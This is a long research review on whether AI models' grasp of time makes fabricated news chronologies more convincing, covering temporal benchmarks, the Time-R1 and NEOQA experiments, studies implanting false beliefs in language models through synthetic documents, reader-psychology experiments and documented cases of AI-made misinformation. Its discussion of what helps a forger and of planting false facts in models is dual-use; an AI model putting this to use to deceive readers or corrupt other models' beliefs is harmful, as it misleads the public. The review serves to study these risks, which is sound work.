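A high score on these tests doesn't always reflect good reasoning. *Unreasonable effectiveness of LLM reasoning* (2025) tested a model that turned a description into a timeline and then answered questions about it. The researchers were surprised that a program applying fixed logical rules did no better at the second step. The model had made reasoning mistakes but offset some of them by guessing correctly on other questions. Lucky guesses raise a benchmark score but are little use to someone who needs the details of a long story to fit together.

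Low scores on these tests can also understate how useful a model would be to a forger. Many of the errors come from not knowing or not finding the real dates, and a forger who invents events can invent the dates as well. GPT-5's 84.7% on puzzles with explicit dates is therefore a better guide to what a forger could do with it than its 55.3% on the original puzzles. A forger also has more latitude, since many different false dates might work equally well, while a benchmark question usually has one right answer.

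GPT-5 can put 43 presidents in perfect order, but none of these tests requires a model to choose the most damaging false date or to write an account that readers believe.

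## Experiments in which models write invented news timelines

A few research groups have had models write news about events that never happened, though none intended to deceive anyone. Liu and colleagues studied whether training in temporal reasoning helps models write plausible future news. Other groups used fictional events to test how well models read, or false ones to study how models acquire beliefs. These experiments offer some evidence about whether temporal skill makes invented news more convincing and how models keep a long invented story consistent.

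### Training a small model to date the news

Liu and colleagues trained Time-R1 from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest models they compared it with have 671 billion.

In the first of three stages, the model trained on only the headlines and short abstracts of more than 200,000 *New York Times* stories from 2016 to 2023. It had four tasks: dating a story to the month, estimating the gap between two stories, putting three stories in order, and filling in a missing month or year. In the last three, it also had to date each story so that it couldn't just guess the final answer.

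The training method was reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. The score for a date shrinks with the size of the error:

score = e^(−α × months of error)

With α at 0.1, the right month gets a reward of 1, a date one month out gets 0.90, and a date a year out gets 0.30. For harder stories, the researchers started with α at 0.07, which gives 0.43 for an error of a year, because a model learns little when its early attempts get almost no reward. They raised α to 0.1 later in training.

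A second part of the score penalises contradictions. Suppose the model dates two stories to March and September 2020 but puts the gap between them at ten months. Those dates are six months apart, so the program multiplies the model's accuracy score by e^(−0.1 × 4), or about 0.67. In the ordering task, an order that conflicts with the model's own dates can reduce the score by up to 80%. The same penalty applies if the model gives all three stories the same date, which would be an easy way to avoid contradictions. These contradictions became much rarer during training.

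By the end of the first stage, the model's average score had risen by about 171.6%. The model had overtaken DeepSeek-V3 and come close to DeepSeek-R1, both of which have 671 billion parameters. The percentage overstates the gain in knowledge, because the scale runs from −0.8 to 1.1 and includes small bonuses for correct formatting and penalties for rambling or missing answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tidier answers.

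In the second stage, Time-R1 was trained to predict dates. Its training data included 7,000 real stories from January to July 2024 and about half as many invented ones, which DeepSeek-V3 wrote and set between August 2024 and February 2025. It was then tested on dating real stories from that later period. Time-R1 scored 0.778, compared with 0.750 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.604 for the original Qwen model.

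Time-R1's score is less impressive than it looks, because the test covers only seven months and a well-formatted answer earns a bonus of 0.1. If each month had the same number of stories, a program that always answered "July 2024" would score about 0.78 by the paper's formula, and one that always answered "November 2024" would score about 0.95. Time-R1 may have gained much of its lead by learning from its training stories roughly which months to expect.

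### News for months still to come

In the third stage, the model wrote news with no further training. The researchers gave it a month and one of eight themes, such as business or foreign affairs, and asked for headlines with abstracts of one or two sentences. A program then picked five varied items per theme, for a total of 40 per month.

To measure plausibility, Liu and colleagues compared these invented items with real stories from the same month. Software converted each text into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Each invented item's score was its similarity to the closest real story, and the month's score was the average over the 40 items.

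| Model | Predicting dates (maximum 1.1) | Similarity of invented news to real news |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 0.604 | 47.66% |
| Qwen with stage two only | 0.733 | 47.93% |
| Time-R1 (stages one and two) | 0.778 | 48.90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.704 | 48.81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.750 | 47.46% |

Time-R1 came first, but all eight models were within 1.8 percentage points of one another, and Time-R1's own score varied by three points from month to month. It beat the original Qwen model in all seven months, so the gain of 1.24 points is probably not just luck.

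The cause of the gain is less clear. Time-R1 had trained on news from 2024, while the original model's knowledge ended in 2023, so Time-R1 may simply have known more about what was in the news. The version with only the second stage of training saw the same 2024 stories but gained just 0.27 points over the original model, which leaves about one point for the first stage. This is the paper's best evidence that practice in dating and ordering events changes what a model writes. But the first stage also used eight years of *New York Times* stories, so the model could have learned the newspaper's usual subjects along with the dates. Skill with dates doesn't track similarity to real news across the other models either. DeepSeek-R1 predicted dates better than DeepSeek-V3, but its invented news was less similar to real news.

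Even a large gain would be hard to interpret as a greater ability to deceive, because the measure mostly captures whether two texts are about the same topic. For January 2025, Time-R1 wrote that technology stocks were under pressure as AI innovations began to shape the market. The closest real headline was about Chinese advances in AI alarming Wall Street investors, with a similarity of 0.67, well above average. The invented item names no company or country and reports no specific event, so it contains very little that could mislead a reader.

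A false headline saying that a bill had passed would probably score well when compared with a true one saying that it had failed, while a skilfully invented scandal might score badly because no newspaper had reported anything like it. The measure also treats each item separately. The researchers asked for items that differed from one another, but the test did not require the items to be consistent about when events happened.

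### Forecasting by late 2026

Time-R1 dates from May 2025, and AI forecasting has improved a great deal since. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between AI systems and professional forecasters run by the forecasting site Metaculus. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led a team of the best bots by 20.03 points per question. Their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, too small to distinguish from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots, rather than only the best, scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals.

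The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different test. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

A good forecaster could help someone write false news about the near future. If a fabricated report says that a minister has resigned, and the minister resigns a week later, few people will notice that the report came too early. This use is narrow because most false chronologies concern the past, where a forecast is no help, and a forger may prefer an unlikely event because it would do more damage. The forecasting contests score probabilities on set questions and don't test whether a bot can write a believable article.

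### Fictional timelines for a reading test

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *NEOQA*, produced something much closer to a full false timeline, to test whether models answer questions from the documents they are given or from memory. To rule out answers from memory, they had GPT-4o invent 15 news timelines of ten events each, with 393 fictional people, organisations and other named things, and 1,800 articles.

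The invented news stayed consistent mostly because of record-keeping. GPT-4o wrote the events in order, with the outlines of all earlier events available, and updated a record of the invented names after each one. It also criticised and corrected its drafts. Each article drew on the outline of a single event and took one of four styles: progressive, conservative, objective or sensational. Each event had twelve reports, which differed in emphasis but shared the same facts.

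The researchers then checked the results in three ways:

- GPT-4o tried to answer its own questions using only the sentences that were supposed to contain the answer. It failed on 1,122 of them, or 42.5%, and the researchers threw those out.
- A second model checked the articles against the outlines. It confirmed 98.1% of the facts that an article was meant to include, and agreed that the article left out 92.2% of those it was meant to omit.
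- Three people answered a sample of 350 questions, and their majority answer matched the official one 94% of the time.

None of these checks tests for contradictions across a whole timeline. The closest is a set of 678 questions about intervals, such as the number of days between the announcement of a public forum and the forum itself. GPT-4o had to answer these correctly from the selected sentences alone, so a conflicting date elsewhere in the timeline could have gone unnoticed. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that language models may introduce "numerous, often intractable inconsistencies within timelines" and that their experiments don't take these into account. They also didn't measure how natural the articles seemed to readers. The collection shows that a 2024 model could produce 120 articles about one invented sequence of events, but not how consistent the chronology was.

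The researchers also gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of the questions with four possible answers and no articles to read. On questions that linked two facts about an invented name, it chose correctly 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. They suspect that one model's inventions follow patterns that a similar model can anticipate. On questions about time intervals, it got 24.4% right, no better than chance.

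When given the invented articles, GPT-4 Turbo answered 84% of the interval questions correctly, but it recognised only 15% of the questions that contained a false premise. One such question referred to a critic's doubts about the cost of a certification programme, when the critic had questioned whether the programme was robust enough.

### Sets of documents about false events

Safety researchers have generated much larger collections to test whether they can change what a model believes, for instance to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on documents written as if a false statement were true. The project, which involved Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used 24 such statements and usually about 40,000 documents for each, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.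 Each document was around 500 tokens, or a few hundred words, and a full set of 40,000 cost about $80 to write with one small commercial model and $16 with another.

Some of the statements were false news, such as claims that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 and that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a similar set in which Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they had in fact rejected.

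All the documents in a set drew on the same description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the statement was true. Slocum and colleagues tested how much this consistency mattered. They started with a poor set, in which documents contradicted the description, mentioned the false claim only vaguely and contained giveaways such as unfilled placeholders for names. They then had Claude revise the documents with a different aim each time. Removing contradictions or stating the claim more directly made the trained model considerably more likely to accept the claim. Making the documents look more realistic had much less effect, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional or absent.

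This experiment is the most direct experimental support for the idea that consistency makes false text more persuasive, but it tested language models in training, not human readers. Each model took in thousands of documents, and who had written them made little difference, whereas a person might read three articles and care a great deal about which newspaper they came from. The experiment also included every kind of contradiction, so it doesn't show how much errors about time contribute.

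Models trained on believable false events usually defended them when another model argued against them, but claims that broke basic laws of physics held up less well. The researchers also looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that would separate implanted falsehoods from things it had learned normally. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for any false event dated after the model's original training data ended, nor for three of the five earlier ones. The later false events were easy to make believable, though, because the researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the false version, in which nothing happened, already sounded more likely.

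The documents did have one telltale feature, which was that they used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

A later paper, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), describes training a model on a smaller set of 200 to 500 documents per false fact, with the fact stated in the model's instructions, so that it learns to believe what those instructions contain. This worked better than telling a model without this training that the fact was true. However, the model still abandoned the belief when someone argued with it over several turns, unlike models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

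### Shared records or better reasoning

For both the fictional timelines and the document sets, the researchers had ordinary models write from a shared written account, so the models didn't have to reconstruct the facts each time. This supports the suspicion that a deceiver with a good list of dates has less need for a model that reasons well about time.

The story-writing tests of Li and colleagues also offer some evidence that structure helps. Most models contradicted themselves more often when they had to build a story from a minimal premise than when they had an opening, an outline or a fixed ending to work with. But structure doesn't seem to be enough on its own. Two systems that wrote their stories in several planned steps made 0.245 and 0.288 errors of timeline and plot logic per 10,000 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.128 without such a system and GPT-5 made even fewer. The test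 didn't run the same model with and without planning, so the two systems might have done worse without it.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a model's grasp of time on the false timelines it writes. GPT-5 differs from older models in much more than its grasp of time, so its cleaner stories can't be attributed to that alone. Slocum and colleagues varied the consistency of the documents, but not the temporal skill of the model that wrote them. Liu and colleagues did vary temporal training, but they measured whether short news items resembled real ones.

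No study has compared the same false story written by two versions of one model that differ only in temporal skill. Researchers would count the contradictions in each story and ask readers which they believed. They would also need to run the comparison with and without a prepared list of dates, because giving both models the list might remove the better-trained model's advantage. Liu and colleagues have released Time-R1, and the Qwen model it came from is also public, so a rough version of the experiment is already possible. However, with 3 billion parameters, these models may write too poorly to fool readers with a long story, in which case a null result would be weak evidence about larger models.

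## Experiments on how readers respond to order, misleading truths and AI-written news

A false timeline does harm only if people believe it and draw conclusions from it. Long before language models existed, psychologists were testing how the order of a story affects its audience, and some of their strongest results come from mock juries.

### The same evidence in a different order

Jurors rarely hear events in sequence, because each witness covers a different part of the story. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, tested whether this affects verdicts. They played 130 college students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 sentences of evidence for the prosecution followed by 50 for the defence. The students then chose between murder and not guilty.

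Everyone heard the same 100 sentences, but the researchers varied their order within each side's case. "Story order" followed the events as they happened, and "witness order" followed the testimony at the original trial. The table shows the share of students who voted guilty.

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

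Story order helped whichever side used it, by 15 to 32 percentage points. When both sides used the same order, the advantages roughly cancelled out. The largest gap was 47 points, between 31% and 78%. Each group had only about 32 students, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 68 points. Even 26 points would be a big effect for a change in order that added no evidence.

Pennington and Hastie explain the result with their story model, in which jurors turn the evidence into a story with causes and motives, then pick the verdict that fits it best. Evidence in story order makes this easier. Jurors prefer a story that is complete, plausible and free of contradictions, and they should be less certain if a second story is just as good. But students who heard both sides in story order were the most confident in their verdicts, even though they had two well-told stories to choose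 from, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

The stories also affected memory. In an earlier study by the same pair, people who had reached a verdict were more likely to "recognise" sentences from the matching story, including sentences they had never heard. Because that study couldn't show whether the story led to the verdict or the other way round, the researchers went on to vary the order.

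*What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a later experiment on how people use a story to assign blame. Twenty students thought aloud about civil cases in which companies had allegedly caused deaths or injuries. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological summary of events. Twelve considered whether the company's conduct had caused the harm, and seven of those did so by imagining what would have happened without that conduct, such as whether the boat would have sunk if the company had run an effective recall.

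In the invented case of the dam, a reader who believes that the council approved the money only after the burst can ask whether an earlier vote would have saved the town. The answer may well be yes, which makes the council look guilty. A reader who knows that the council approved it a week before the burst has to ask something less damning, such as whether the repairs could have started sooner.

### When order doesn't help

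Order doesn't always have the effect the story model predicts. For *Narrative Plausibility* (2003), Canter, Grieve and colleagues stopped people in central Liverpool and asked them to rate short statements from imaginary crime suspects. Ten ratings, on qualities such as truth, logic and honesty, gave each statement a score between 10 and 100. The table gives the average scores.

| Statement | In order | Out of order |
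|---|---|---|
| Burglary, clauses rearranged (first study) | 69 | 57 |
| Homicide, clauses rearranged (first study) | 59 | 71 |
| Homicide, clauses shuffled differently (second study) | 67 | 54 |

The first study had 80 participants, each of whom read one statement. Across both crimes, order made no difference on average, because in the homicide case the disordered statement unexpectedly scored higher than the ordered one. Canter and colleagues think the opening sentence was responsible. The disordered homicide statement began with the suspect realising that a young man had been killed, and readers may have taken this for a summary of what was to come. A new disordered version that didn't begin with the outcome scored 13 points lower than the ordered statement.

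The second study is weaker than its statistics suggest. Each of its 60 participants read two versions of the same statement and could compare them. The analysis also treated the 120 ratings as if they came from 120 people. But the explanation for the odd result is plausible, and it matters for journalism because news articles often open with the outcome and then go back to explain it. Readers are used to this, so a news article may lose less by departing from chronological order than a witness does.

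Both teams changed the order in which people heard or read about events, but meant to keep the order in which the events were said to have happened the same, so neither tested a false chronology. Their disordered versions were more like flashbacks or badly told true stories than lies. The results suggest that a tidy sequence can make an account more convincing, and a forger can supply one as easily as an honest witness can. An honest account pieced together from several sources may even seem less convincing than a forged one.

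### Order as a clue to cause

A false chronology changes what readers think came first, and people infer causes from order, sometimes against better evidence. *The order of things* (2014) summarises experiments published by Lagnado and Sloman in 2006, in which people inferred causes from the order of events even when they knew nothing about the mechanism, and even when the order conflicted with other clues, such as which events tended to occur together and what happened when someone intervened. Similarly, a person who heard two alarms, one just after the other, might go on believing that the first had set off the second even though switching off the first made no difference.

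People also use order to rule out causes. In *Time in causal structure learning*, Bramley, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants sequences of events and asked how the events were connected. A statistical model that rejects any explanation in which an effect comes before its cause predicted the participants' judgments well. The model also favours explanations in which the delay between cause and effect is about the same each time, and people could use the variability of these delays even when the order alone was uninformative.

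A false order could therefore suggest a cause, as when a dinner with the minister appears to precede a contract, or remove one. If a timeline moves a company's safety warning to after an accident, readers can no longer credit the warning with having prevented anything worse. The findings on intervals suggest that wrong dates might matter even when the events stay in the right order. However, people in these experiments learned from repeated observations, whereas a scandal normally happens once.

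Beliefs about cause can also change the order in which people think events happened. In Bechlivanidis and Lagnado's *Time Reordered*, people watched a clip of three objects in which one started to move before the object that seemed to push it. Viewers reported the order that made causal sense instead of the one they had seen. When asked to pick out the clip they had watched, they preferred one in which the supposed cause came first. The researchers ruled out inattention as the explanation.

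If reading works at all like this, someone who is already sure that the council caused the disaster might misremember a correct timeline in a way that supports that belief. But reading news is very different from watching shapes move on a screen, because readers get their dates in words, can go back to check them, and have opinions about ministers and councils that nobody has about shapes. These experiments make it likely that readers infer causes from the order in a news story, but they don't show how often this happens.

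### True headlines about vaccines

The best evidence from real news concerns a headline that gave two events in their true order, with the true interval between them. In early 2021, the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story headed "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", adding that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was investigating why. The headline invites readers to infer that the vaccine killed the doctor, without saying so. It also leaves out that when a country vaccinates millions of people, some will die within two weeks of the injection for unrelated reasons.

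Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much stories like this one reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. Their method had three steps:

- In experiments with 18,725 people in total, they showed participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories, some true and some false, and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated.
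- They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.
- They combined each prediction with the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

False claims lowered the intention to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points in the experiments, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news summary from an infectious disease research centre. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful reliably predicted its effect, whether or not the headline was true.

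On Facebook itself, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view than sceptical stories that nobody had flagged, but few people saw them, so they did far less damage overall. Flagged links got 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links, while the *Tribune* story alone got 54.9 million. Allen and colleagues estimate that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged sceptical stories lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

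Only the first of the three steps was an experiment. The 46-fold figure depends on a model's predictions for thousands of headlines that the researchers never tested, and on the assumption that glancing at a link on Facebook has the same effect as reading a headline in a survey. The outcome was also the intention to get vaccinated, so a fall of 2.28 points among 233 million users would mean about 5.3 million fewer people planning to get vaccinated. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) gives a lower figure of up to 3 million people who went unvaccinated, based on an exploratory analysis. The imbalance between flagged and unflagged stories is so large that it would probably remain even if both numbers are several times too high.

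The body of the *Tribune* article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain. But most people who see a link on social media never open it, as MIT Sloan points out. Setting out the full sequence of events in an article is therefore a weaker defence against false timelines, because it can't correct the impression left on readers who see only "died two weeks after".

The 0.3% figure supports Simon and colleagues' argument that people see very little misinformation, but it covers only stories that fact-checkers had flagged. A chronology made of true events might never be flagged, and a respectable outlet might repeat it. The vaccine study doesn't show that such a chronology would be as persuasive as the *Tribune* headline, which had the advantage of being true and coming from a well-known newspaper.

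### News articles written with AI

The available comparisons suggest that readers don't find a story less trustworthy when a machine wrote it. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues' *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) compared six articles from real covert campaigns, which had probably served Russia or Iran, with versions written by the language model GPT-3. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI gives the sample as 8,221 people, chosen to represent the United States by geography and demographics. The AI articles were about as persuasive as the real propaganda.

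*Generative propaganda* repeats much of this test with articles that propagandists had published. The Russian-linked site in that study, DC Weekly, at first copied most of its stories word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT. On about 20 September 2023, it began using an AI model to rewrite other outlets' stories, with instructions about tone. One article still contained the model's note that its text was critical of US support for the war and "adopts a cynical tone".

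The researchers randomly selected ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period. They recruited 892 American adults and kept 880 in the analysis. Each person read articles from only one period, then rated on five-point scales how much they agreed with the author's main point and how credible they found the website.

Both sets of articles substantially increased agreement compared with a baseline. The older articles did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Credibility differed between the two periods by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05, so a large change in either direction is unlikely. Readers were also no less willing to share the newer articles.

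This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the site changed its sources at the same time. After the switch, it took most of its material from Fox News and Russian state media. The survey doesn't show whether a rewritten Fox News story was more or less persuasive than the original. The older articles also set a low standard. AI text that matches articles copied from The Gateway Pundit may not match the work of a careful human forger.

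Both experiments used GPT-3, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Newer models presumably write propaganda at least as well. Neither experiment varied whether an article's dates were right, so the results don't show whether readers notice wrong dates.

How much readers already know about a subject may matter more than who wrote the article. The students in the mock jury had presumably never heard of the defendant. That may be one reason why just rearranging sentences changed their verdicts so much, while hundreds of political advertisements barely influenced voters in the study that Simon and Altay cite. If so, false timelines should be most effective on unfamiliar subjects, about which readers have no settled opinion and few other sources.

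### Chatbots and false memories

A chatbot can change what people remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them about it. The questions for some participants included five that assumed something false. People who answered these questions with a generative chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as those who answered them in a survey, and more than three times as many as a control group. The number of false memories the chatbot induced had not fallen a week later.

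The comparison with the survey form matters most because psychologists have long known that leading questions distort memory. The chatbot added to the distortion by discussing the answers. A question can also assume a false order, such as "What did the man do after the alarm went off?" when it refers to something he did before the alarm. It is harder to guess whether people absorb a false order as readily as a false detail, since a false order conflicts with two memories instead of one.

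### An experiment with a false chronology

None of these experiments showed readers a false chronology written by AI, though such an experiment would not be difficult to design. The mock juries heard true sequences told out of order, the Facebook users saw true headlines, and the propaganda studies didn't vary the order of events.

Researchers could use an invented case like the dam and write three versions of a news article about it, each describing the same events at about the same length. The first would tell the events in the order they happened. The second would use a clear flashback, for example by opening with the burst and then explaining that the council had approved repairs a week earlier. The third would falsely state that the council approved them only after the burst. Comparing readers' responses to the first two versions would show the effect of storytelling, as in Pennington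 and Hastie's experiment, and comparing responses to the first and third would show the effect of the false order.

A person would write one set of articles and a language model another, for six versions in total. If the false order of events shifted blame by the same amount in both sets, AI would matter mainly because it makes such articles cheaper to produce.

Each participant would read one version, say how much the council was to blame, and then place the events on a timeline. The timeline task is essential because, without it, a null result could mean either that readers noticed the order but didn't care, or that they never noticed it. Some participants should see only the headline, because few people open the links they see.

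By a standard rule of thumb, the study would need about 400 people per version, or 2,400 for all six, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of readers who blame the council. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 4,400 people per version, or more than 26,000 in total. The study would also need several stories, since the homicide statement in Liverpool showed how easily one opening sentence can reverse a result. At least one story should be about people or parties the participants already like or dislike, to test whether a false order changes minds or mostly gives people a new reason for what they already believed.

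## Documented cases and counts of AI-written disinformation

Fact-checkers, academics and AI companies have documented a great deal of false and misleading material made with language models, but very little of it involves a false chronology. In the best-documented case of a false chronology, the wrong date came from a shop's website, and the error seems to have been unintentional.

### A book dated before the shooting

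On 10 September 2025, a gunman shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University. Within hours, people found a book for sale on Amazon called *The Shooting of Charlie Kirk*, subtitled as a comprehensive account of the attack, its aftermath and "America's Response". The e-book cost $6.99, and the listing gave its publication date as 9 September.

A video with a screenshot of that date appeared on X the same day. On the 11th, one user asked how a book about the shooting could have come out the day before it, and another asked who had staged the assassination. The date was wrong, but if it had been right, whoever wrote the book must have known about the shooting in advance to describe it in detail.

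Putterman (2025), in *AI-generated book about Charlie Kirk assassination wasn’t published before the shooting*, and Tereszcuk, in *'The Shooting Of Charlie Kirk' Book Was NOT Published On Amazon*, asked Amazon for an explanation. The company replied on 12 September that the book had gone on sale "late in the afternoon on September 10th" and that a technical issue had made the listing show the wrong date. It had removed the book for breaking its content rules. Neither fact-checker found any other book by the supposed author, Anastasia J. Casey, and Putterman concluded that the name was probably made up.

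Only Amazon can see its upload records, so its statement is the main evidence for the true date. The other evidence is consistent with it. The archived listing that Tereszcuk cites is from 10 September, and Putterman found that the book drew on news reports and law enforcement statements, which didn't exist on 9 September.

The evidence that AI wrote the book is good but indirect. An AI detector gave a 92.8% probability that AI wrote the description on the sales page, but that score does not cover the book itself. The book's timing and byline are perhaps better evidence than the score, since this full account of a shooting went on sale the same afternoon under a name with no other publications.

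This was in effect a backdated document, though apparently an accidental one, whereas some Russian-linked sites have backdated articles on purpose. People were reacting to the book's listing, so the model's grasp of time didn't matter. The rumour would have been the same even if the book had been full of contradictory dates.

AI did make the book faster to write, and quick AI-written books make small dating errors more dangerous because an error of one day can reverse the order of two events only if they happen within a day of each other. If a human author had taken three weeks to write the book, a listing that was wrong by one day would still have dated it well after the shooting, and nobody would have noticed. PolitiFact had already dealt with similar claims about an AI-generated e-book after the Maui wildfires of 2023.

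The OECD's *AI-Generated Books Spread Misinformation on Amazon After Charlie Kirk Assassination*, an automatically written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls AI's role "pivotal" because nobody could have produced such books so quickly without it. That is fair, but the entry leaves out Amazon's error, without which this book would not have looked like evidence of foreknowledge.

The rumour doesn't seem to have lasted. Putterman (2026), in *Charlie Kirk’s assassination, one year later*, lists the book among the early falsehoods. The theories that gained ground afterwards, about an exploding microphone, a mismatched bullet, Israel or an inside job, didn't depend on the rumour.

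### A chart that ran into the future

In October 2026, millions of people saw a chart that included several dates still in the future. The chart appeared after drone attacks on three data centres belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine. Wannenmacher (2026), in *AfD-Bots nach Yandex-Angriffen*, dates the attacks to the 8th, the 9th and the night before the 11th, and attributes at least the first two to Ukraine.

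On 11 October, people began sharing a line graph with the German title "Daily activity over 3 months". It supposedly showed online activity around the AfD, a far-right German party, dropping by 30% and then by 56%. Robin Schlingheider, a German Green city councillor, posted it on Threads and thanked Ukraine. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted it on X with the caveat "If confirmed, this is telling". His post got more than 4 million views, according to *Ingen dokumentation for, at angreb på russiske datacentre har udløst fald* (Vistisen, 2026). Pelle Dragsted, a prominent left-wing Danish politician, shared another post with the chart and wondered whether the same was true of the Danish right.

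The chart's time axis ran to 15 October. Lead Stories' *FAKE Chart Shows Future AfD Bot Activity Drop* (2026) used a one-day grid over the end of the chart to show that the line continued for four days beyond the date of the posts and recovered a little. Faktenfackel's *Yandex-Angriffe und AfD-Bots* points out that the lowest point was near the end of the axis, so the biggest fall was still in the future when people cited it as proof. This was easy to miss because the axis had labels only every two weeks.

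The chart presented a projection as fact. It has no source, method or unit of activity, and nobody knows whether anyone calculated the projection or simply invented the numbers.

A real event at the same time made the chart more believable. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, recorded that automated requests from one Yandex network had fallen to 0.4% of their recent peak. But these requests came largely from crawlers, the programs that read web pages for a search engine. Reuter (2026) explains in *Aus brennenden Rechenzentren in Russland wird kein Bot-Ausfall bei der AfD* that people had confused these crawlers with social bots, the fake accounts that post political messages. Bot traffic from Russia as a whole had not clearly fallen. Even so, the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* and the German magazine *Focus* repeated or supported the rumour.

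There was little data on the accounts. CeMAS, a German research centre that monitors extremism, had seen no drop in artificial likes and reposts but thought it was too early to tell. According to figures from X's chatbot Grok, German-language posts mentioning the AfD fell by 19.3% from Saturday to Sunday, while posts mentioning the Social Democrats fell by 36.8%. If those figures are right, the AfD's decline was not unusual, but Wannenmacher couldn't reproduce them.

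It isn't established that AI made the chart. Schlingheider apologised on 12 October and wrote that it had "turned out to be AI-generated", but he had copied it from someone else's post, which has since disappeared. The news site Cybernews also called it AI-generated. Reuter reported only that Raphael Wimmer, a computer scientist in Regensburg, suspected it. Faktenfackel reviewed these accounts and concluded that the question is open and the chart's origin unknown. None of them cites the original file, a prompt or a confession from whoever made the image. It seems likely that AI made the chart, but a person could have made it with a drawing program.

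Whoever or whatever made the chart was bad at temporal reasoning. If the line had stopped at 11 October, fact-checkers would have lost their simplest proof that the data were false. A better model might avoid this mistake. Even with it, the chart reached millions of people, much as the novelists in the experiment by Li and colleagues missed most of the planted contradictions.

### How much disinformation do machines write?

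Individual cases don't show how common AI-written disinformation is. The most careful attempt at a count is *Beyond speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which applied two AI-text detectors to MultiClaim, a multilingual collection of social media posts that match claims examined by professional fact-checkers. A post counted as machine-written only if one detector gave it the highest possible score for machine authorship and the other didn't give it the lowest. By this rule, the machine-written share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Each year had about 25,000 posts.

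Macko and colleagues conclude that machines wrote or modified at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. They multiplied 1.85% by 0.93, the detectors' lowest precision on any test set with known answers. About half the texts in that test set were machine-written, a far higher share than in MultiClaim, so the detectors' precision on MultiClaim is probably lower than 0.93.

A better estimate starts from the rate of false alarms. If the true share of machine text is s, the detectors should flag

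flagged share = s × (share of machine texts caught) + (1 − s) × (false-alarm rate)

Solving for s with the error rates from three of the paper's test sets gives quite different answers.

| Source of the error rates | False-alarm rate | Machine texts caught | Implied share, 2021 | Implied share, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed texts, 15 languages | 0.25% | 52% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| News articles, 11 languages | 0.93% | 74% | 0% | 1.3% |
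| Social media posts, 22 languages | 1.08% | 50% | 0% | 1.6% |

On two other test sets, the detectors' false-alarm rate was around 5%, more than the total share of posts they flagged in MultiClaim. Those rates can't apply to MultiClaim, but they show how much the detectors' errors vary with the material. If the error rates for social media posts, the material most like MultiClaim, apply, fewer than half of the posts flagged in 2023 would be machine-written.

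The increase is more reliable than the share measured in either year. If the detectors' false-positive rate was the same in both years, the extra 0.92 percentage points must come from machine text, and the true share must have risen slightly, by about one to two points. The data are old, and a count for 2026 would almost certainly be higher.

Macko and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show significantly more use of language models for disinformation than for legitimate purposes. The detectors flagged as machine-written 1.36% of the posts that fact-checkers had rated false and 0.76% of those rated true, but only 786 posts were rated true, so the second figure represents about six posts. In a separate collection of news articles about American elections, the detectors flagged 3.27% of fake articles and 2.61% of real ones.

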